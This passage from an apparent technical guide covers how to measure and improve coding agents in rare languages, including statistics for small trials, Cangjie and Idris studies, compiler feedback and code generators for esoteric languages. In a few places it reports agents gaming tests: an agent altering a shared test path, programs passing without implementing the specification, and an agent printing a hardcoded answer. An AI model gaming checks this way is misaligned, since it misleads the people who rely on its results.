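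An estimate of 100% does not mean that success is certain. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will still fail all three attempts 0.8% of the time. Putting the observed 80% straight into the probability calculation gives 99.2% for at least one success in three attempts and 51.2% for three successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the first formula, shows that this shortcut underestimates the chance of at least one success on average. Milletarì and Kundu show that it overestimates the chance that all k attempts succeed.

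The exact formula for all k successes gives zero whenever c is less than k, which is why *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut. A team can avoid this problem by making many more attempts than the k it wants to measure.

Both formulas apply to whole attempts, not to individual tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates the mistake with a program that passes four of its ten tests. Entering n = 10, c = 4 and k = 5 gives 97.6%, a high score for a program that failed most of its tests.

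The team should also estimate the chance of three successes in a row for each task before averaging. If an agent always succeeds at one task and never at another, the average chance is 50%. Pooling the attempts first gives a success rate of 50% for both tasks, and so a chance of only 12.5%.

### How errors compound

A small trial may suggest that an agent gets 95% of small components right. If a program has 20 such components and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36% (0.95²⁰). To get the whole program right 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each component right about 99.5% of the time.

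The assumption that components fail independently is only a rough one. One misunderstanding of how COBOL stores negative numbers could cause faults in ten components at once, while a program without that mistake might have none. In the extreme case, where all 20 components are right or wrong together, the chance of a correct program is 95%, not 36%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting model but not a confirmed law, and finds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

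Testing and repair can also raise the chance of success. Suppose the agent's own tests expose four in five faulty components and the agent repairs each of them correctly. The error rate per component falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 82%. In a rare language, the gain depends on which errors the agent makes. A compiler catches syntax errors, but an agent that mistakenly treats Lua lists as starting at zero may repeat the mistake in its tests, which would then miss it.

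Evidence on how well agents repair their own errors is mixed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from a substantial share of their errors without help, typically within two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concluded that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake.

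*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it leaves out runs in which the agents fixed their mistakes. The findings are compatible if agents quickly fix errors that produce an obvious symptom and leave the others uncorrected.

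None of this gives a team a reliable way to predict success on a large program from success on small ones, so at least some of the trial's tasks should be as large as the biggest job the team plans to give the agent.

### How little a small trial proves

Suppose an agent succeeds at 18 of 20 different tasks, with one attempt at each. Its observed success rate is 90%, but a 95% Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The true failure rate could be almost one in three or as low as one in 35. With observed success rate p, number of tasks n and z = 1.96, the interval is

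(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives an impossible range of 77% to 103%. If all 20 tasks succeed, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval extends down to 84%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that the familiar formula usually makes error bars too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, and the free Python library SciPy can calculate either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small pass-or-fail trials.

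An agent that completes every task in a trial may still fail on later ones. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 tasks without a failure, so 60 straight successes are barely enough to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% rate with the same confidence takes about 300 tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks don't count as extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because there were still only 20 tasks.

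A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more tasks and more attempts per task. Suppose it can afford 60 runs, and the agent's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The standard error under Milletarì and Kundu's formula is 6.5 percentage points for 60 tasks with one attempt each, 8.3 for 20 tasks with three attempts each, and 12.9 for six tasks with ten attempts each.

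More tasks give a better estimate of the overall success rate, but a single attempt at each can't show how consistent the agent is. Preparing tests for a new task also takes more work than rerunning an old one. Twenty tasks with three to five attempts each is a reasonable compromise for a first trial. A trial of this size can show that an agent is hopeless or clearly promising in a language, but not that it is safe to leave unsupervised.

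Bjarnason and colleagues advise calculating the number of tasks in advance from the smallest difference that matters. If each language has its own tasks, a trial needs about 80 per language to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% in Python to 60% in COBOL. Using the same tasks in both languages usually reduces that number.

### How published comparisons went wrong

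Luu examined two widely shared comparisons of programming languages, and the faults in both are easy to repeat in a private trial.

One comparison counted the tokens in short solutions to trivial problems from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming tasks. It also left out the reasoning and corrections, which, as Wu and colleagues note, can use far more tokens than the final program.

The other comparison, Endoh's *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, did run an agent. Claude Code wrote a simplified version of Git, the version-control program, in 13 languages, two of which were also tested with a type checker. Each of these 15 configurations had 20 trials of two stages, for a total of 600 runs, all with the now superseded Claude Opus 4.6. Concise code was not always cheap to produce. The OCaml programs averaged 216 lines and cost $0.58, while the Ruby programs averaged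 219 lines and cost $0.36.

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh said this might be coincidence, but noted that both languages have unusual concepts, such as Rust's rules about memory ownership. Luu traced the Rust failures to the test with the broken file path. The first Go agent later pointed that path to its own program, where it stayed for all the runs that followed. When Luu scored the Rust programs properly, they all passed. In one of the failed Rust runs, the agent had complained that the tests were wrong, and although Endoh took this for a hallucination, the agent may well have been right.

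Luu found other faults. Two of the tests could pass even when the value they were meant to check was wrong. The agents could read all the tests, and many of their programs passed without implementing large parts of the specification. These problems undermine the correctness scores more than the cost figures, which may be a fair guide for programs of about 200 lines. But InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) introduced the study by saying in general terms that statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive.

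Simple precautions would have prevented or exposed most of this. If each attempt runs in an isolated copy of the environment, and grading happens in a clean one, an agent can't affect another agent's score. Running the tests on a deliberately wrong program could have revealed the two that ignored the values they were meant to check. Someone should also read the log of every failed attempt, and of a few successful ones, before attributing failures to the language.

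A language model that grades code quality adds another source of error. Senior SWE-Bench uses one to judge whether solutions are "tasteful". Luu had an agent repeat the grading ten times on the same solutions, and the verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. The benchmark also fails any solution at least twice as long as the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 failed one Elixir task under these rules, although its code appeared to do exactly what the reference did, over more lines. A team that wants to judge style should have programmers who know the language check a sample of the verdicts.

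### Cost per accepted result

An agent that costs less per attempt can cost more per correct result if the team has to discard most of its work. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. By this measure, an agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $50 per correct result, while one that costs $30 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $40.

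The calculation should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking. If reviewing each attempt takes $100 of a programmer's time, the two agents cost $300 and $173 per accepted result. The better agent's advantage grows from $10 to $127, and the price of tokens hardly matters. Review may take longer in a rare language, where few people can do it, so the team should time it during the trial. "Accepted" should mean that the result passed the hidden tests and that a reviewer would approve it for the real system.

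The formula assumes that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next attempt. This assumption is wrong if the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest. The 50% average success rate suggests that two attempts per task will be enough on average, but no number of attempts will finish the other half. The team should calculate the cost separately for each task and use the cost of a human programmer for any task the agent never completes.

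## Giving the model documentation, examples and a compiler

If a trial shows that an agent can do a team's tasks in Python but not in the team's own language, the team can try supplying the missing knowledge before retraining the model. The team can provide a syntax guide, examples, documentation, a compiler or lookup tools. These don't change the model, so they have to be provided again in every session.

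The fullest comparison of these methods uses Cangjie, a language Huawei released in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS devices. For *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent about six weeks translating 248 Python problems into Cangjie by hand. Their benchmark, CangjieBench (March 2026), has 164 tasks from HumanEval that each ask for a function and 84 tasks that each ask for a class, a group of functions that share data. They checked that their tests accepted correct solutions and rejected deliberately broken ones.

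Six models attempted the problems either unaided or with one kind of help: a short syntax guide, retrieved Cangjie code, or retrieved documentation. Three of them also worked as agents that could read the documentation and run the compiler. The table gives those three models' pass@1, in percent, when they worked from a written description.

| Method | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder | Tokens per task (Qwen3-Coder) |
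|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 4.8 | 15.3 | 2.8 | About 1,000 |
| Syntax guide | 50.4 | 40.7 | 33.9 | About 3,300 |
| Retrieved code | 33.9 | 23.0 | 16.5 | 1,700–4,600 |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2 | 23.8 | 14.1 | 1,700–4,600 |
| Agent | 66.9 | 31.9 | 19.0 or 21.4, depending on the harness | 34,000–248,000 |

Newer models have replaced all six, so the differences between methods are more useful than the scores themselves.

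### A short syntax guide

The guide takes up 2,146 tokens, or a few pages, and covers 20 topics such as variables, loops, strings and classes. Putting it at the start of every prompt raised each model's score by 22 to 46 points.

The guide gives a model correct forms to copy. Without it, the models borrowed from better-known languages:

```
Borrowed form            Cangjie
if x > 0:                if (x > 0) { ... }
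for i in range(n):       for (i in 0..n) { ... }
|acc, x| acc + x         { acc, x => acc + x }
```

The first two borrowed forms come from Python and the third from Rust. Errors like these accounted for 84% of the unaided failures. They stopped about 1,190 of the 1,488 unaided attempts, but only about 280 of the attempts made with the guide.

Failures from wrong library calls rose from about 175 to 330, and type errors, such as mixing two kinds of number, also became more common. The guide probably didn't cause most of the wrong library calls. Cheng and colleagues classified each failure by its first error, so a program that used to stop at a misplaced bracket could now get far enough to reveal a call to a nonexistent function. A few pages can cover most of a language's grammar but not its whole library.

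The guide helped less on larger tasks. With it, GPT-5 solved 64% of the single functions but only 24% of the classes.

### Worked examples and retrieval

A worked example pairs a task with a correct solution, so it shows what individual constructs look like and how they fit together. It helps mainly with the constructs it contains. A prompt can't hold examples of every construct, so many systems use retrieval, in which software splits the documentation or a collection of code into passages, searches for those that match the task and adds the best few to the prompt.

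In CangjieBench, retrieval did worse than the syntax guide for all six models. The search matched keywords and returned three passages. For a task about string prefixes, it found documentation on lists, and the model then called `substring`, a function that Cangjie doesn't have. A programmer would have looked up "slicing", but the task description didn't use that word. The collection of public code was also small, and many library functions appeared in it once or not at all. More than half of the failures with retrieval still came from borrowed syntax.

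A better search changes the results. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, built a separate benchmark, confusingly named Cangjie-bench, that includes 155 problems from HumanEval. Their search compared meanings instead of keywords, returned five passages per query and let the model write several queries.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
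| Unaided | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| One round of retrieval | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Up to five rounds of retrieval | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Agent with search, type lookup and a compiler | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

The weak results in CangjieBench are therefore evidence against keyword search over a thin collection, not against retrieval in general. Shen and colleagues didn't test a syntax guide, so we don't know whether a short one would also beat their better retrieval method.

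Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of these problems without help, whereas GPT-5 solved 7% of the HumanEval tasks in CangjieBench. Each research team made its own translations, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to justify trying several current models unaided before writing any documentation.

Retrieving both examples and documentation can work better than retrieving either alone. Dutta, Singh and colleagues found this in *RAR*, an earlier experiment with three Microsoft languages, including Excel formulas. For Gleam and MoonBit, Giagnorio and colleagues found that further training helped more than examples or retrieval.

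### Compiler feedback and the Idris exercises

A compiler can point out particular mistakes in the model's code, which documentation can't do. In a compiler-feedback loop, software compiles the model's draft, sends back any errors with the code and prompts the model to correct them. Once the program compiles, the software runs tests and sends back any failures in the same way.

In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) of the University of Southern California tested this with GPT-5 and Idris, a functional language with about 2,300 public repositories. The 56 exercises came from Exercism, a site for practicing programming. Without help, GPT-5 solved 39% of them in Idris, compared with 74% of the shared exercises in Erlang and 90% in Python. The researchers then tried each kind of help separately on the exercises GPT-5 had failed.

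| Help | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Error messages from Exercism, one round | 27 |
| Error messages from Exercism, five rounds | 27 |
| A manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| An Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Local compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

The published gains add up only if the starting figure was 23, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

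The last method raised the success rate from 39% to 96%. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* reports that Li had expected an improvement of about 10%. On the hardest exercises, most rounds dealt with compiler errors, and programs that compiled usually needed few further corrections. The study doesn't show exactly how many of the additional exercises were solved because of the compiler, since the last method also used test failures and allowed more rounds. More rounds alone probably don't explain the improvement, because five rounds of Exercism's messages worked no better than one round.

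The errors help explain why the loop worked so well. Only 11 of the roughly 355 compiler errors in the first drafts were type mismatches, even though Idris is known for its demanding type system. About two-thirds involved names that were undefined or ambiguous. A compiler identifies the wrong name in the program being written, so a manual doesn't have to anticipate the mistake.

One exercise, Bob, asks for a program that gives a different reply to a question, a shout, a shouted question, silence and anything else. GPT-5's first draft wrote the default case the way Haskell does, and the final version used an ordinary `else`:

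```idris
-- First draft
| otherwise = "Whatever."

-- Final version
else if isQuestion t then "Sure."
else "Whatever."
```

The draft also imported modules that Idris didn't have and called undefined helper functions. After five rounds, GPT-5 had removed those imports, written the missing functions and passed every test.

GPT-5 reached 96% after seeing its test failures and correcting them before the final submission, so this is not a score on hidden tests. It also can't be compared with the 90% in Python, where GPT-5 had no feedback. The exercises are short and public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. In two exercises, each repair caused new compiler errors, and GPT-5 still had no working program after 20 rounds.

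In a blog post quoted by ITPro, Krishnamachari said that AI tools can now "transcend their initial training". That is true of GPT-5's output within each exercise, but the loop didn't teach it Idris in any lasting way, so GPT-5 would still need the compiler for the next exercise.

### What makes a compiler's feedback useful

A strict compiler finds many mistakes before the program runs and shows where each one is in the code. In a language with static types, it can reject a call to a missing function even if no test reaches the branch containing the call. Lua reports the same mistake only when that line runs, so an agent whose tests miss the line may never see it.

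Compiler feedback also helps more when the error messages are clear. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 699 tasks in C. Each model had up to five attempts to get a program to compile. On the tasks where feedback helped most, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to missing functions by 87%, because the messages identified the line or the function. When a model had written Python instead of C, the messages listed many C errors without identifying the actual problem, and these failures fell by only 44%.

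Nearly all the models produced at least 92% of their successful programs within three attempts. If a model has made no progress after several rounds, different information, such as a page of documentation, may therefore help more than another attempt. However, some Idris exercises took many rounds to solve, which is a reason to allow more than three attempts.

The agent also has to run the compiler. *Trellis* (2026) examined attempts by three open models that ended with compiler errors. In 17% to 38% of these, the agent never compiled the affected file after introducing an error. A harness that automatically checks each file after an edit would avoid this.

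### Programs that compile but do the wrong thing

A compiler checks whether a program follows the language's rules, not whether it does what the user wants, so it did not report the wrong payroll deduction in Legacy-Bench.

Kjellberg and colleagues checked by hand how the C programs behaved on three tasks, covering 48 programs written with compiler feedback and 48 without. Feedback cut the number of wrong programs from 26 to 14, but the number that fully solved the task rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the improvement came from programs that partly solved the task. C is a high-resource language and the study included no frontier models, so its figures don't transfer to a frontier model working in COBOL, but any compiler can accept a program that doesn't fully solve its task.

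Code that compiled often failed the tests in CangjieBench too, where the agents had a compiler but not the grading tests. GPT-5, working in Codex, wrote code that compiled in 68% of the class tasks but passed the tests in only 32%. When it also had a working Python version of each class, about as many compiled (66%), but 58% passed. Cheng and colleagues think the agent could use the Python version because it had several turns to remove Python syntax. But the compile rate didn't rise, so the gain more likely came from the Python code specifying behavior that the description left open.

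Without an agent loop, the same kind of reference could make results worse. GPT-5 with the syntax guide solved 64% of the single functions from a description but 45% when the prompt included a Python solution. Its compile rate fell by about the same amount, which suggests that it copied Python's syntax. A team that wants to use an existing program as a reference should therefore let the model compile and revise its translation.

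Tests can catch errors that a compiler can't, but they locate them less precisely. A failed test may show that a total was $275 instead of $125 without showing which of 400 lines caused it. An agent can repeat its own misunderstanding in the tests it writes, so someone who knows the intended behavior has to supply at least some of the expected results.

### Tools for looking things up

Retrieval usually happens before the model starts writing. Tool calling lets the model look up information as it writes. The model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a type, and the harness runs the lookup and returns the result. This is most useful for the library errors that remain when the model already has a syntax guide.

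*Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared retrieval, agents, tool calling and feedback-guided generation. Tool calling was especially effective for low-resource languages, which gained more from it than high-resource languages did. High-resource languages benefited more from agents and retrieval, probably because the models already knew them well. These results make sense if a model can plan and revise from memory in a language it knows, such as Python, but needs exact facts about a language it barely knows.

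Shen and colleagues measured what individual tools contributed by removing them one at a time from the Qwen3-Max agent.

| Tools available | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All | 73.5% |
| No browsing of the documentation's contents | 65.8% |
| No lookup of types | 57.4% |
| No search by meaning | 53.5% |
| No running or testing of code | 53.5% |

Without a way to run code, the agent did barely better than retrieval alone. Removing the type lookup, which returns a type's functions and their descriptions, lowered performance by 16 points even though the agent could still search the same documentation. The type lookup is therefore a good choice for a team that can build only one specialized tool.

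Many languages already have a language server, a program that gives code editors completions, errors and facts about a project through a standard protocol. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) proposes using these servers to guide models and counts 302 of them on the protocol's official website. A team should check whether its language has one before building its own lookup tool.

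Tools don't make up for a weak model. In CangjieBench, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder scored lower as agents than when they were given only the syntax guide. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, 2026) likewise found that more interpreter calls improved strong agents but barely helped weak ones. Some of the strong agents wrote Python to generate the unfamiliar code.

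### One repair loop, turn by turn

Shen and colleagues published a successful run in which Qwen3-Max wrote a Cangjie function that checks whether a date such as "03-11-2000" is valid. The function has to split the text, convert the parts to numbers and check that each is in range.

In the first two turns, the agent searched for how to split a string and how to convert one to an integer. It then guessed a path to a documentation page, but the path didn't exist and the result was empty. It next listed the documentation's contents, and by turn 5 it had found the page on conversion. In turn 6, it ran a small test of only the conversion.

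The first complete draft came in turn 7 and failed. Cangjie can return an optional value, which holds either a number or nothing, and the draft handled it incorrectly. A mistake of this kind, and a way to correct it, look like this:

```cangjie
// Wrong: month may not contain a number
let month = Int64.tryParse(parts[0])
if (month > 12) { return false }

// Right
match (Int64.tryParse(parts[0])) {
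    case Some(month) => month <= 12
    case None => false
}
```

The agent spent turns 8 and 9 searching the documentation and looking up the type. Its next draft failed in turn 10 with an undeclared identifier because an import was missing. It looked up the library's path in turn 11, added the import and passed the public tests in turn 12. The program also passed the private tests used for grading.

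Each failure in this run produced a message that led the agent to a specific search. If the function had accepted April 31, the compiler would not have reported the mistake, and the agent would have needed a test that included that date to find it.

### Ten drafts or one agent

Twelve turns use far more tokens than one draft, because the model rereads the earlier turns at each new one. In CangjieBench, GPT-5 as an agent used about 470,000 tokens per task, roughly 80 times as many as it used for a single draft with the syntax guide.

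Cheng and colleagues therefore tried using tokens for independent drafts instead. With ten drafts per task, GPT-5 produced at least one correct program for 78% of the tasks, compared with 67% for the agent, and used about an eighth as many tokens. But the comparison favors the drafts, because the benchmark's own tests were used to identify the correct one, while the agent had one submission and couldn't see those tests. A team without a good test suite would have no easy way to tell which of the ten programs was correct.

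The researchers conclude that the syntax guide is the best choice under any practical budget, with an agent reserved for work that needs it. That advice suits a product that answers thousands of small requests, but it is less convincing for a team building substantial software. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the agent costs less than a dollar per task, far less than a programmer's time. Large projects also require an agent to read files and make changes that fit together, and CangjieBench has no tasks of that kind.

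The team can combine the two methods. The agents in CangjieBench had the documentation but not the syntax guide. Adding the guide to an agent's instructions takes little effort and should keep it from having to work out the basic grammar from compiler errors, although the study didn't test that combination.

### What to prepare for a private language

A company with its own language has to supply everything the model would otherwise have learned from public code. It should start with a short reference guide that covers the grammar, the most common library functions and how the language differs from the one it most resembles. The guide should also include rules that readers can't infer from code, such as whether amounts are in cents. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions helped a model when they stated requirements that the code didn't show, but restating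 readable code didn't help.

The guide belongs in the instruction file that the agent reads at the start of a session. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found that instruction files and agents' own notes accounted for 60.5% of agents' interactions with documentation, while reference documentation for library functions accounted for 1.3%. Agents may need that reference documentation more often in an unfamiliar language but may not open it unprompted, so the instructions should specify when to consult it.

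*How a New DSL May Survive in the Era of LLMs* (Cotton, 2026) describes an experimental language for web applications. The language's command-line program generates the instruction file for agents, which makes it easier to keep the file consistent with the language. With only that file as guidance, an agent built several demonstration apps. The language embeds familiar ones such as SQL and Lua, so a more unusual language would probably need a longer guide.

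The examples should be complete programs that compile. The team can recompile them automatically whenever the language changes, because a model will copy an outdated example as readily as a current one. A few dozen short examples, indexed by the functions they use, are likely to be more useful than a large archive of old code. They should cover what the model most often gets wrong, as shown by the compiler errors in the team's trial.

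The agent then needs a checker it can run from the command line within seconds. If the real compiler runs only on a mainframe or takes ten minutes, a separate program that checks only syntax, names and types would still catch most of the errors that dominated the Cangjie and Idris studies. The team should confirm that the checker agrees with the real compiler, or the agent will waste time correcting valid code.

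Better error messages may be the cheapest improvement of all, since the company controls the compiler. Many older compilers print little more than a code and a line number. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting*, a 2026 paper on adapting fixes between versions of a program, converts compiler output into the faulty line, the exact faulty token and an explanation before passing it to a model. For a hypothetical insurance language, the change might look like this:

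```
Before:  E1043 line 14

After:   line 14: code = substring(policy, 0, 3)
         error at "substring": no such function
         to take part of a text, write policy[0..3]
```

The second message gives the agent the correction as well as the location. It would also help the company's programmers.

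## Having the model generate code from a language it knows well

Documentation and a compiler help a model write a rare language correctly, but a strong agent can sometimes avoid writing much of that language. It instead writes a program, in Python or another familiar language, that prints source code in the rare one. This technique is called metaprogramming, and the program is called a generator. The clearest evidence about metaprogramming comes from languages that no business uses.

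### Simple problems in five strange languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set models 80 simple problems, such as adding two integers, sorting numbers and converting Roman numerals. A solution had to pass all six of a problem's tests. The models attempted every problem in five languages that their inventors made deliberately strange:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and no names or functions.
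- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that can run up, down or sideways.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has functions but no variables.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' dialogue does the arithmetic.

In March 2026, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, although the best models solved 100% of them in Python and JavaScript. The problems that models solved in these languages were all from the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference.

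Every prompt also included documentation, which was 80 to 140 lines long for most of the languages. A short guide helped models a great deal with Cangjie, but Cangjie has the variables, loops and functions of popular languages, so models mostly needed the guide to correct details. Befunge-98 organizes programs in an unfamiliar way, which is much harder to learn from a prompt.

The kind of error also differed between languages. In Brainfuck, the most common of the five languages, 12–20% of results were compile errors and 55–65% were logic errors, in which the program ran but printed the wrong answer. In Unlambda, 88–95% of results were compile errors, and in Whitespace all were. Sharma and Chopra suggest that a model with a little exposure to a language learns its syntax but not how to build algorithms in it, while a model with almost no exposure can't write a valid program. This pattern resembles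 the change from wrong results in Racket to syntax errors in Gleam.

However, the five languages are a poor test of this explanation because their grammars differ so much. Almost any text with matching square brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, since the interpreter ignores every character that isn't a command. Whitespace normally ignores visible characters too, but the grading software rejected them, and the models kept adding headings and code markers. Befunge-98 also has fewer tagged repositories on GitHub than Whitespace (86 versus 125), yet it had far fewer compile errors.

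The *EsoLang-Bench* website, also by Sharma and Chopra, gives a different breakdown, in which 93.4% of the errors in Befunge-98 and 59.2% in Shakespeare occurred at runtime. Rarity probably contributes to the shift towards compile errors, but the nine-language study is better evidence of this than *EsoLang-Bench*.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

In a follow-up published in June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the problems in order, in one session per language. It could save files, write scripts and run its programs on a local interpreter any number of times. It could submit up to three solutions per problem, and after each one it saw only how many of the six hidden tests had passed.

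The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with each model's score on the 500 Python issues of SWE-bench for comparison.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
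| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The six models, all since replaced by newer ones, scored within seven points of one another on Python issues but differed by as much as 88 points in the strange languages. A team with a private language should therefore not choose a model by its SWE-bench score.

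Chance explains little of the spread. The researchers ran every session three times, and no agent's total for a language varied by more than two problems. The harness doesn't explain much either, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved only one or two fewer problems when run in OpenCode, the harness that Kimi used. The Kimi result is less certain because the study's configuration identifies the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model, so the 11.3% may not describe Kimi K2.5.

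The 11.2% and 99.7% results are not directly comparable because the two studies tested models under different conditions. In the first, most models had no tools and could revise a program at most five times, although the feedback showed them the expected output of each test. The agents in the second never saw those outputs, but they could run code locally without limit and reuse code from earlier problems. The second study also dropped a language in which the models had solved almost nothing, and it used newer models.

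Access to an interpreter wasn't enough by itself. In the first study, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 both had an interpreter but solved only 13.8% and 12.5% of the problems in Brainfuck.

Results changed the most in Whitespace. No model had solved any problems in it before, but it became the easiest of the four languages for every agent. Claude Opus 4.6 began its session by writing an 84-line Python program to generate Whitespace code. To print the letter A, the model could then specify the number 65 and a print command, and the program produced the exact sequence of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

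### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

The fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers, shows how the strongest agents worked. Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move a single pointer one cell right or left. The commands `+` and `-` add one to the current cell or subtract one from it, and square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell is zero. The other two commands read and print one character.

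Input arrives as characters, so the digit 5 appears as its character code, 53. A short program that converts two digits, adds them and prints one digit works for 2 + 3 but not for 5 + 7. The tests also include negative numbers and 999 + 1, whose total doesn't fit in a cell. Codex with GPT-5.2 had failed this problem in the first study, and its later attempts included programs that printed a fixed answer such as 12.

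Claude Opus 4.6's first submission, a program of 1,884 bytes, failed too. The agent then wrote a small Python library for producing Brainfuck. The core of such a library keeps track of the pointer, as in this simplified version:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
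        self.pos = cell

    def move(self, src, dst):   # add src to dst and empty src
        self.goto(src); self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src); self.code += "]"
```

Calling `move(2, 5)` at the start of a program produces `>>[->>>+<<<]`. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to count those arrows, and recount them in every affected line if the data moves to another cell. With the generator, the agent changes one number and the Python code recalculates the arrows.

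The agent's library also reserved cells for named purposes and could produce code that ran only under a given condition. It stored each number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for the sign. To add 999 and 1, the finished program adds the last digits, writes 0 and carries 1 to the next column, as people do on paper. Each cell only has to hold a small number, so the size limit no longer matters.

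The agent combined these parts into a script that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck for the problem. This program was 13 times as long as the failed one and passed all six hidden tests. For the next problem, multiplication, the agent used the same library to generate 27,631 bytes. When a generated program failed a local test, successful agents corrected the generator and regenerated the whole program instead of editing the Brainfuck.

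The published accounts of the first submission differ. A summary of the agent's files lists the 1,884-byte program as handwritten. In a transcript from a session with looser rules, the agent wrote a Python generator from the start, and its first program passed only two of the six tests because it kept each number in a single cell and couldn't handle negatives. If the transcript describes the same attempt, the improvement came from switching to decimal digits rather than from using a generator. In either case, the generator made the better design practical, since it took 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which few people would write by hand.

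GPT-5.4 xhigh arrived at much the same design, with a Python class that tracked the pointer and assigned names to cells. Neither agent had instructions to use a generator.

### Results without a generator

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested whether the generators caused the success by having the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. They also had the agents write generators in JavaScript and Rust. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

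| How the agent produced Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 27 | 29 |
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |

Without generators, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 50 fewer problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37 fewer. Both also did far worse in Befunge-98. JavaScript worked about as well as Python, so the benefit comes from writing the generator in a familiar language, not from Python in particular. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with Rust, which may be partly chance but is still a reason to let the agent use the language it handles best.

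The ban may exaggerate the effect somewhat. The researchers enforced it by removing the agents' access to the command line, which also prevented the agents from using scripts to create test inputs or check many cases at once. Poorer testing could account for some of the lost problems, but a loss of 50 out of 80 is probably too large for it to explain most of them.

The direct-writing scores, 34% and 36%, are also well above 13.8%, the best Brainfuck result in the first study. So newer models and more generous limits probably account for part of the improvement between the two studies, and generators probably account for most of the rest.

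### Written advice and working code

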